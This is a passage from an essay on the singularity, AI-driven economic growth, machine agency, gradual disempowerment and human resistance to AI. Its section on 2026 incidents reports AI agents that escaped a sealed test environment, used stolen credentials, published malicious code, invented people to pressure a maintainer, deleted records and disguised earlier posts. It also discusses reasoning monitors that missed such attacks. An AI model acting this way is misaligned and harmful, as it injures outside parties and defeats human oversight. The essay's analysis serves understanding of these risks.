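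In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described a related problem in the performing arts, now known as Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, but the players' pay has to keep up with pay in industries that have become more productive. Concert tickets therefore get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying them, work that never becomes more productive takes up a growing share of spending.

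Baumol's cost disease slows growth because an economy's growth rate is roughly the average across its sectors, weighted by spending. Suppose the automated sectors grow by 30% a year and everything else by 1%. If the automated sectors account for half of spending, the economy grows by 15.5% a year. If falling prices reduce their share to 5%, the economy grows by only about 2.5%, even though the automated sectors are still growing by 30%.

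Nordhaus looked for the cost disease in 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. Categories with the fastest-falling prices tended to lose some of their share of spending, but this reduced growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Telecommunications, internet services and other information goods gained share as a group. The cost disease has therefore been mild so far, though a much faster fall in the price of automated work could make it worse.

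### How easily tasks must substitute

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones combined automation and the cost disease in a 2017 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, the economy performs many tasks. Machines do a share β of them and people do the rest, and σ now measures how easily one task can substitute for another. If σ is below 1, it follows from their equation that even an unlimited number of machines can multiply output by at most

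1 / (1 − β)^(1/(1−σ))

compared with an economy without automation. When σ is zero, every product needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. The limit becomes much looser as σ rises.

| Share of tasks automated | Most that output can rise, σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |
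| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 10 billion times |

The familiar limit of "ten times at most" is therefore the strictest case, because it assumes that nobody can use less of the slow work, for example by watching a recording instead of going to a concert.

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, growth can't accelerate without limit while people still have to do a fixed share of the tasks in both production and research. If it is above 1, growth can explode even though some tasks still need people, because the economy can shift away from those tasks. If it is exactly 1, partial automation is enough for explosive growth, provided that machines do a large enough share of research and new ideas don't become too much harder to find.

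The model is also consistent with ordinary growth. With σ at 0.5 and no other technical progress, output per person grows by about 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year and investment keeps up. Growth of 20% would require machines to take over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year, including tasks that earlier machines could not do.

Nobody knows the value of σ well enough to rule out either outcome. Nordhaus reviewed estimates of a related quantity, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the whole economy, and could not reliably distinguish it from 1. σ could also change as machines learn new kinds of work.

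### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low forecast comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published in 2024. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years. He expected labour costs for these tasks to fall by 27%, and labour made up a little over half of their total cost. Multiplying the four numbers gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade.

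Three of these inputs now look too low. The 20% came from judgements about early language models, which could not work on their own for hours. The 23% came from research on computer vision, where firms often had to pay for a custom system. One language model can serve many purposes. The 27% came from experiments in which people used AI as an assistant, so it leaves out the larger savings from an agent that completes a task by itself.

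Acemoglu's first two inputs imply that AI would take over about 4.6% of tasks in ten years. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an *Economist* article in The Nightly, reports that Americans were using generative AI in 5.7% of work hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. Using AI in an hour of work is not the same as automating it, and Epoch's trial shows how much correction the output can need. Still, Acemoglu's figure allows for little further automation over the next eight years.

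More generous assumptions don't produce explosive growth either. If AI could affect 40% of tasks, firms automated half of those and labour costs fell by half, productivity would rise by about 5.5% over the decade, or roughly half a percentage point a year. That is eight times Acemoglu's result but would still look like normal growth. The method adds up savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out machines that build more machines. Acemoglu also set aside AI's effect on scientific discovery, which he did not expect to matter much within ten years. That omission is harder to justify after the mathematical results of 2026.

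### If machines can replace workers

Tom Davidson made the opposing case in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). The interviewer in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* describes explosive growth as a sustained period of growth at least ten times the rates usual in the richest economies.

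Today, investment brings diminishing returns because it adds machines without adding people to use them. If workers receive 60% of income, a standard production function implies that doubling all machines and buildings raises output by only about a third. But if AI systems and robots can do the work, doubling the machines also doubles the workforce, so output doubles.

How fast such an economy grows depends on how quickly its machines pay for themselves:

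growth rate = share of output invested × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation

An economy that invests a quarter of its output, owns capital worth three years' output and loses 5% of that capital to wear each year can grow by about 3.3% a year. If its machines took one year instead of three to produce output worth what they cost, it would grow by 20% a year without any further invention.

Inventions would then speed up growth further. For most of history, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. A workforce of machines could restore it, because owners can use extra output to build more workers. Growth could then accelerate even if the returns to research did not exceed 1, the threshold for a loop that improves only software, because the number of machines would already be growing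 in proportion to output.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) makes a related argument without assuming from the start that machines can do everything. In its model, production generates data, which make machines better at each task. Data and capital together make output infinite in finite time, though neither can produce unlimited growth alone. Output still becomes infinite if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, because machines eventually replace people within each task. A low elasticity of substitution measured today therefore wouldn't rule out explosive growth later, but the result depends on machines eventually learning the hardest tasks from data.

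Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth. They concluded that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They were unsure how strictly governments would regulate AI, how soon physical resources would run short and how quickly automation would proceed.

Moll and Imas agree that a textbook model can produce explosive growth, but they think growth is very unlikely to exceed 10% a year in the next 10 to 15 years. Growth that fast would require automation to spread quickly through the whole economy and people to keep spending heavily on what machines produce. Someone would have to buy all the output, and firms would have to invest enough to make it. AI would also have to automate research, and cyberattacks would have to be limited enough not to destroy too much of the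 gain.

Continued spending on automated goods is the hardest of these conditions for an engineer to judge. As everything else gets cheaper, people may pay more for a human teacher or for land near a city, and the cost disease would then hold growth down however capable the machines became. Moll and Imas consider growth of 4% to 5% a year a more reasonable baseline. They have bet that growth in American output per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, so they could win even if growth reached 12%.

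There is little sign so far that machines can produce more machines without people. Stanford's tracker measures the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, across the whole supply chain. That share would be 100% if factories, mines and transport ran without people, but it has been flat or falling slightly.

### Quiggin on the demand for computing

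In *Singularity draft review* (2005), on Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, the Australian economist John Quiggin asked how much computing people would want to buy as it became almost free. He wrote that computers might keep doing mostly the same things at almost no cost, in which case computing would shrink as a share of the economy and add less and less to growth. Alternatively, digital technology might take over one industry after another, as it had already done in photography and music, and those industries would start improving as fast as computers.

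The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Each halving of the price multiplies spending by 2^(ε−1). After ten halvings, computing costs about a thousandth as much as before, and spending on it has fallen to a quarter if ε is 0.8, stayed the same if ε is 1, and quadrupled if ε is 1.2. Quiggin called this a knife-edge because the economy continues on its familiar path only if ε stays very close to 1.

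He also suggested why the elasticity might be 1. If each doubling of computing brings the same additional benefit, as it roughly does in weather forecasting, buyers will spend the same amount on computing whatever its price, which is what an elasticity of 1 means. Many AI benchmarks have followed a similar pattern, though an agent that can replace an employee might be worth far more than one that is slightly less capable.

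Quiggin was less certain that cheap computing can't transform the economy than people who cite him sometimes suggest. In 2005 he thought ε was a little above 1, and he would not rule out unprecedented growth. He reposted the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), writing that it already contained the analysis needed for the current debate about AI and growth. In November, he applied it to AI in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). Demand is growing fast as AI gets cheaper, but perhaps not fast enough to repay the companies building data centres. He found it "a bit more plausible" that AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, but thought nobody could be sure.

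### What the figures for 2026 show

Growth in American productivity has recovered from a weak period but is barely above its long-run average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Over the full year, productivity rose by 2.4% and output by 2.6%. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2% since 1947.

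Productivity rose by 5.0% over the year in non-financial corporations but fell slightly in manufacturing. Labour's share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Nordhaus's model predicts a fall, but if the remaining 47.3% grew at the 0.47 points a year he projected, it would take another 70 years to reach 80%.

AI may have caused some of the recovery. A February 2026 Fortune article quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who thinks AI is contributing a lot because output in information and communication industries has risen while employment there has fallen. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published in July, offers another explanation. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, then slowed their hiring, which raised output per hour without any new technology. The industries that had kept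 the most surplus workers later cut hours the most, while none of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries would make the largest cuts.

CSIS has the better evidence for the years it covers, but its industry data on productivity end in 2024, before AI agents came into wide use. It notes that output growth rose to about 5% a year in the late 1990s boom, whereas the recent productivity gains came mainly from slower growth in hours worked. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% with no change in hours, which looks more like the 1990s, but one quarter isn't enough to establish a new pattern.

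AI's present contribution may also be too small to detect in productivity figures that statisticians keep revising. Bank of America's economists estimated it at 0.1%, according to a May article in Fortune (2026), though they expect an eventual gain about ten times as large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth over the past year from 2.1% in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4% in the revised release, a change three times as large as AI's estimated contribution.

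Economic statistics may never capture some of the gains from AI. Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, reports that the Nobel laureate Michael Spence expects AI to transform the economy while barely showing up in statistics. Output statistics miss much of the value of free services, such as a chatbot that answers a medical question. But Nordhaus pointed out that if businesses were getting much better technology than the statistics show, the industries using it would have unexplained jumps in productivity. He found no broad sign of this up to 2014.

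Even perfectly accurate economic figures for 2026 could not show which model is right. Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu expect explosive growth only after machines can replace most workers, so ordinary growth before then is consistent with their view. Acemoglu's method and the bottleneck models also predict ordinary growth at this stage. In Nordhaus's simulation, where the singularity eventually arrives, growth takes about 70 years to become too fast to plot on his chart.

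## Machines as tools and machines as agents

Economists' growth models usually treat machines as capital, meaning that somebody owns them, decides what they produce and collects the income. Many singularity forecasters expect capable machines to become actors with their own plans, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain a tool under human control. In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations while trying to finish tasks people had given them, and both sides can cite the attacks as support for their view.

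### Degrees of machine agency

People who disagree about whether AI systems are agents often have different degrees of agency in mind.

| Degree of agency | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a task | Follows a procedure that someone specified | A payroll program pays staff on the last day of the month |
| Choosing means | Receives a goal and works out the steps | A coding agent reads a bug report and decides which files to change |
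| Persisting | Keeps the goal when a plan fails and looks for another way | The agent can't install a program it needs, so it writes a replacement |
| Setting its own ends | Pursues a goal that nobody gave it and that serves no assigned task | An agent finishes its work, then keeps buying computing time for a project of its own |

Companies already sell agents that choose their means and persist. The agent with its own project is invented.

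An agent that keeps collecting money may only need it for the assigned task, even though its persistence can look like an independent aim. One way to find out is to cancel the task, or offer an easier way to finish it, and see whether the agent stops collecting money.

Agency also differs from intelligence. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but pursues no goal after it has produced its answer. A thermostat has almost no intelligence, yet it keeps a room at 20 degrees as the weather changes. Whether a system is conscious, meaning that it has experiences, is a separate question, and we can predict whether an agent will get round a spending limit without answering it.

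Lawmakers can grant legal personhood to something that has no goals, as New Zealand did for the Whanganui River in 2017. An AI agent can work towards a goal for thirty hours without any legal standing. Personhood could still add to a machine's power by allowing it to own property and so keep what it earned.

### Why capable machines might become actors

Good's ultraintelligent machine would have to stay docile to be the last invention people need to make, and he did not show that it would. Bostrom later gave two reasons for doubt, which Kasirzadeh (2024) explains in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. According to the orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a more intelligent machine is not necessarily kinder. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different final goals lead to similar sub-goals, such as staying switched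 on and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any goal.

In Bostrom's best-known example, people tell a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill them to avoid being switched off, then turn everything within reach into paperclips. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis. Claude helped to prove the hypothesis without taking over the Earth's resources, but this is only mildly reassuring because Claude, unlike Minsky's machine, didn't have the power to do so.

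The argument shows that resources would be useful to a machine, but to seize them, the machine would also have to plan far ahead, expect to succeed and care little about permission or harm. Limiting its goal would not reliably prevent this. Bostrom pointed out that a machine with a fixed number of paperclips to make could keep gathering resources to recount them, if it cared only about the probability that the number was right. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether developers can train machines to respect limits that get in the way of a task.

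People may also give machines autonomy voluntarily. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that firms that keep strict human oversight will lose to firms that don't. Suppose an agent finishes a job in ten minutes, then waits fifty minutes for approval. A competitor that skips the approval can do six times as many jobs with the same agent. Countries face similar pressure, especially in defence. Vinge expected competition to drive people to build superintelligent machines, and on this account it also drives them to stop supervising their machines.

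### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that intelligence is not the same as power, which they take to mean the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have accumulated knowledge, tools and organisations. Similarly, a system that can prove a theorem can't move money unless it has access to an account.

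Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of human control into two steps: AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and that power then leads to the loss of control. Writers on superintelligence often assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving powerful machines safe aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from getting dangerous amounts of power. They think the story of an AI that seizes the world's resources to make paperclips skips the stage at which it would have to be given power. A company would try a system on small jobs before giving it factories, and a system that misread instructions so badly would fail the small jobs.

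This addresses the worry about misunderstanding better than the worry about deception, because a system that behaves well only while it lacks power would pass every small trial. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on with better training and testing.

"AI as Normal Technology," an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs, much as many factory workers went from making things by hand to tending machines. The work would include specifying tasks, monitoring systems and auditing results. Reading everything an agent does is seldom practical. If agents make 10,000 decisions a day and a reviewer spends two minutes on each, one person can check 240 in an eight-hour day. A random sample of that size will quickly reveal a mistake that occurs in one decision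 out of twenty, but it has only a 2.4% chance of including a single disastrous decision made that day.

Limits on access work better against rare disasters. A bank that prevents an agent from paying out more than $1,000 at a time blocks every larger payment, whether or not anyone is watching. Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of control includes such limits as well as human review. The limits barely slow the agent down, which weakens the argument from competition. They also think competition can favour caution. General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, lost its permit in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. GM closed the robotaxi business the following year, while its more cautious rival Waymo expanded. But competition favours caution most when failures are visible and the company has to pay for them.

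The distinction between intelligence and power is sound, but some abilities can easily turn into power. An agent that finds security flaws can use them to get access that nobody granted it. Persuasion could have the same effect, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become much better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. Their position therefore depends on how well limits on AI systems hold up against the abilities of those systems.

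### The "self" in self-improvement

At present, an AI agent that helps to train a new model usually doesn't change its own weights, the numbers it learned in training. Its developer gets a different model, although "recursive self-improvement" sounds like something an agent does for itself. Salvaggio asks what the "self" refers to and argues that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

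Salvaggio doubts that the loop will get far if it contains only AI agents. The agents are usually copies with the same training, so they tend to choose similar tasks and make similar mistakes. He compares this to the feedback noise produced when a microphone is too near a loudspeaker. Something outside the loop has to supply variety and judge the results. In an experiment he cites, agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers by human scientists, who then graded the work. The agents could do the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

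Copies of a model can produce different work if developers give them different information, instructions and tools. But Salvaggio is right that the system now improving itself is a company, made up of people, chips and models. A company could set off an intelligence explosion by delegating more and more research to machines that pursue only assigned goals. This complicates the arguments of both camps, because an explosion would neither require AI to have goals of its own nor show that it had them.

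### What agents did in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed serious incidents in 2026. Each occurred during a security exercise in which agents had to break into a practice system. OpenAI's incident was the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

In September, Anthropic reported four incidents in which a configuration error left its models connected to the internet, although it had told them they had no access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one of the same name, copied the company's user data and deleted records.

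AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

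| Agent | Who was affected | Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent in the Hugging Face incident | Hugging Face | Forbidden; the agent got out |
| Mythos 5, tested by Anthropic | 15 systems and a security company | Left open by mistake |
| Opus 4.7, tested by Anthropic | A company and its users | Left open by mistake |
| An internal research model, tested by Anthropic | Owners of unrelated accounts | Left open by mistake |
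| An early Opus 4.6, tested by Anthropic | Other outside parties | Left open by mistake |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by AISI | A software maintainer and others | Allowed on purpose |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 overstepped the limits of the exercise. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages for other agents, some of which found them and reused its accounts. The count therefore does not imply a one-in-five chance of misconduct, even for that exercise.

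Anthropic first thought its models had attacked real targets because they mistook the internet for a simulation, as Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning. Anthropic then reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning and recklessness.

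AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. The model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A model's written belief that it is in a test is therefore a poor excuse for what it does there.

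These incidents show great persistence and, on a small scale, instrumental goals, since Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for something it needed to finish the task. But the assigned task accounts for everything the agents are known to have done. Anthropic found no sign of "goals beyond the assigned task", and some of its models tried to stop. The internal research model ended its attack when it realised that the target was real, although it carried on in most reruns. AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of its test environment.

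Anthropic was assessing its own products, though it agreed to let METR investigate independently. It said the models in its four incidents did not cooperate or hide anything, but that assurance doesn't cover AISI's tests, where agents used one another's work and one edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone challenged them. An agent that deceives someone to complete a task can be as dangerous to that person as one that does so for a private aim.

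Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that people determined what these systems were able to do and made poor choices. Developers had switched off safeguards that products normally have, AISI had chosen to allow internet access, and Anthropic had failed to cut it off. An ordinary human review stopped the worst attack in AISI's tests, though AISI warns that the margin was sometimes narrow. The Hugging Face incident is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain, because OpenAI had sealed the environment and the agent used its own ability to get out.

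Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen did better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is still too often for an agent with access to anything important.

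Security testers ask a model to attack something, so their tests probably exaggerate how often agents would do this in ordinary work. But Anthropic (2026) also describes an incident that did not come from a test. After a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, the agent, here too persisting with a task, published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

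### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control even if every machine did exactly as it was told. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work. No society has ever done without that work, so the second reason is easy to overlook. If machines take the work over, institutions will have less reason to serve people, who will also have less leverage over them.

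Firms have to provide what people want because people earn money by working and choose how to spend it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output. If AI systems do most of the work and also choose suppliers and investments, more of the economy could serve other firms' machines rather than people. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between *relative* disempowerment, in which people get richer but control less, and *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

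Suppose people direct 60% of an economy's spending, and then the economy grows tenfold while their share falls to 10%. They now have about 1.7 times as much to spend. But if the price of land also rises tenfold, in line with total spending, they can afford only a sixth as much land as before. Machines could make entertainment and medical advice almost free and still outbid people for land and energy.

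The argument about culture is that AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could keep harmful beliefs alive without human followers. Until now, a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users shared its conversations, which became training data, and later models from other companies could easily imitate it. This is weak evidence that culture could continue without people, because people spread Sydney's remarks when they found them funny or alarming.

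Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, which is partly why they have often granted them education and political rights. States that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might be too. Automating the police and army could also remove a last safeguard, the ability of officers and soldiers to refuse to fire on a crowd. Norway remained democratic after it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth, but it still needed its citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the government.

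Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct one another. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their profits to influence the government and public opinion. All of this could happen because firms, officials and consumers each chose the cheaper or more convenient option, even if no machine sought power.

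### Accumulating damage

In gradual disempowerment, institutions may work very well but no longer serve people. Kasirzadeh describes a different danger, in which institutions become fragile and break. She contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

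Suppose a society can at first survive shocks up to size 10. Each year, new disruptions reduce this limit by 3 and repairs restore 2. After eight years the limit is 2, so a shock of size 3, which the society could have survived easily at the start, now causes a collapse. If repairs restored 3 a year instead, the limit would never fall. The danger depends on whether societies can repair damage as fast as it accumulates, which can't be judged from any single disruption.

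Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake material has ruined public debate, surveillance has weakened trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too divided to respond together, so regional conflicts grow into wars.

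The scenario shows how familiar harms could combine, but not how likely this is. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. But the pandemic is also evidence of resilience. Connections spread vaccines and aid as well as failures, and world output fell in 2020 but passed its earlier level the following year.

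The two accounts also imply different precautions from those against a sudden takeover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and the result of many systems interacting, so testing one model before release would reveal little of it. Kasirzadeh recommends that regulators in different sectors share data on how harms combine and that the most advanced AI be overseen centrally. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes and how hard laws have become for people to understand.

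### Whether slow change leaves time to respond

Gradualists generally count slow change as an advantage because it gives people time to notice problems and correct them. That works only if the people who notice still have the power to act. In the first year, a company can easily reverse a decision to let AI choose its suppliers. Ten years later, reversing it is harder because the staff who knew the suppliers have left, nobody has trained replacements, and competitors all use AI. Yet each step was small and reversible at the time.

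The economic bottlenecks that may slow growth also offer some protection against gradual disempowerment. If important work still needs people, they can strike, demand higher pay or refuse to cooperate, and governments will still need their taxes. Disempowerment becomes much more plausible if AI can replace people at nearly everything, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect for decades. They also predict that people will increasingly work at controlling AI. Those workers would have leverage if they had real authority to stop a system, but very little if they only approved decisions they couldn't understand.

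Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts underestimate how strongly people would resist. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss countermeasures, including mandatory human oversight and higher taxes on AI revenue. They expect such limits to be mainly stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that impose limits may fall behind those that don't. They also suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests at machine speed. Delegates could help people keep up, but people would then rely on machines to tell them whether other machines were serving them well. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

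## Human resistance to machines

Singularity forecasters usually expect deliberate resistance to AI to fail, while gradualists expect it to help determine how fast change happens. Each side can point to a precedent. Power looms spread through Lancashire despite riots, but nobody has produced a verified human clone nearly thirty years after scientists announced the first cloned sheep.

### Resistance and friction

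| Form of resistance | Example | What it mainly slows |
|---|---|---|
| Non-use | A patient insists on a human therapist | Use |
| Workplace bargaining | Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on AI | Use |
| Professional rules | Judges fine lawyers who cite cases that a chatbot made up | Use |
| Lawsuits | Authors sued Anthropic over pirated books, and it agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion | Development, by raising its cost |
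| Local opposition | A county refuses permission for a data centre | Both |
| Regulation | The European Union makes developers assess the risks of their most capable models | Both |
| Prohibition | The European Union bans AI that gives citizens social scores | Whatever the law names |
| Restraint by developers | A company holds back a model it considers dangerous | Use, or development if the company stops training |

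Friction is the delay that would remain even if everyone wanted the change, such as the year a hospital might take to connect its records to an AI system. If the hospital's nurses refuse to work with the system, that is resistance. Some cases are mixed. Legislators wrote the rules for medical devices to keep unsafe products away from patients, not to slow AI, but the rules now delay it.

The distinction between friction and resistance matters for forecasts because the two may move in opposite directions as AI improves. Better AI can help install itself and train staff, which reduces friction. But it also threatens more jobs and frightens more people, so resistance may grow. Chalmers's motivational defeaters include this kind of deliberate resistance.

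The effect of resistance also depends on what it slows. The Hollywood contract stops studios from requiring writers to use AI, but it has no effect on which models OpenAI trains. Someone who fears an intelligence explosion should therefore care mainly about resistance that slows work at the AI laboratories.

### What the forecasters assume

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that outlawing these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

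A ban that only one country obeys can delay a technology as well as change who gets it first. Suppose the leading country is eight months ahead and stops. Its rival then gets there first, but at least eight months later than the leader would have, and later still if it had been copying the leader's ideas. The leading country may not want to give up its lead for that delay. Vinge himself allowed that people could still influence how the singularity begins.

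Belief in his argument can also help make it true. Fisher and Severini note that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to achieve it first. An executive who is sure that superintelligence will arrive whatever she does has little reason to hold back and a good reason to build it before a competitor does.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that regulation had had "no measurable effect" on the trends he tracked, and that only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop them. His main example was stem cells. He thought the American government's limits on funding for embryo research had only sped up work on other ways to get the same cells, such as reprogramming skin cells. He was right about that. Shinya Yamanaka reprogrammed mouse skin cells in 2006 and human ones a year later.

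His other example, genetically modified food, has not gone as he predicted. He saw Europe "beginning to approve" it and expected the benefits to overwhelm the opposition. Two decades later, farmers in the European Union grow just one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, nearly all of it in Spain and Portugal. Europe does import modified soya for animal feed, but public opposition has had a large effect, keeping a useful technology out of most of the continent's fields for a generation.

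Kurzweil's claim is also weaker than it sounds. His central trend is the price of computing, and hardly anyone has ever campaigned against cheaper computers, so we can infer little from the trend's survival about what would happen if people did.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in that their products could copy themselves (Joy, 2000). He did not believe that anyone could build adequate defences in time, and he saw "relinquishment" as the only realistic alternative. By this he meant that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

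Joy's precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The weapons were very hard to create but would be easy for others to copy, so the United States was safer if nobody created them. This reasoning applies quite well to AI models, which are expensive to train and cheap to copy. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme, and the convention provided for no inspections that might have detected this. Joy recognized that verification would be hard. He thought it would require inspections of commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale, and engineers willing to report their employers.

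The replies came quickly. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" that would become a dystopia once somebody had to enforce it. He pointed out that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are much easier to detect. That failure was only partial, since only nine countries have them although dozens could have built them.

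Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, was less dismissive of relinquishment. He called broad relinquishment "economic suicide" and thought it would drive research underground, where terrorists would have a monopoly on the expertise. But he accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that engineers should never build nanomachines able to reproduce in the wild. By his account, he and Joy disagreed only about how much to give up.

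The argument that a ban would drive development underground doesn't fit frontier AI very well at present, because a large data centre can use as much electricity as a city and is beyond the reach of most terrorist groups. The argument will fit better over time. If software efficiency triples every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 400 in five years, and inspectors who could enforce a ban now might find it nearly impossible by then.

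In his 2008 paper *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis expected much more violent resistance. He called godlike machines "artilects", the people who want to build them "Cosmists" and the people who don't "Terrans". A third group, the Cyborgs, would want to become artilects themselves, and the Terrans would treat them as Cosmists. As robots became cleverer each year, political parties would form around the issue, then people would start burning robot factories and assassinating chief executives. The Terrans would know that they could not win once artilects existed, so they would have to strike early, and the Cosmists would expect this and arm themselves.

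The incentive to strike before an opportunity passes is real and has started wars before. The rest of de Garis's argument is weak. He predicted billions of deaths by extrapolating from the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, but no war since 1945 has come near that trend. His evidence for a bitter split is that audiences at his talks usually divided about evenly on whether humanity should build artilects, but many countries divide evenly on important questions without a civil war. He also reports that most people, including himself, were torn, and people that ambivalent seem unlikely to fight a war over the question.

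The gradualist view requires much less human resistance than Joy's or de Garis's. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, each hospital, court or union only has to keep some control over its own use of AI, as institutions have routinely done with other technologies. Nobody has to stop AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures such as a ban on its development. Because their assumption requires less, it is more likely to hold, but it also gives them less to say about what could slow a laboratory.

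### Jedlička's social singularity

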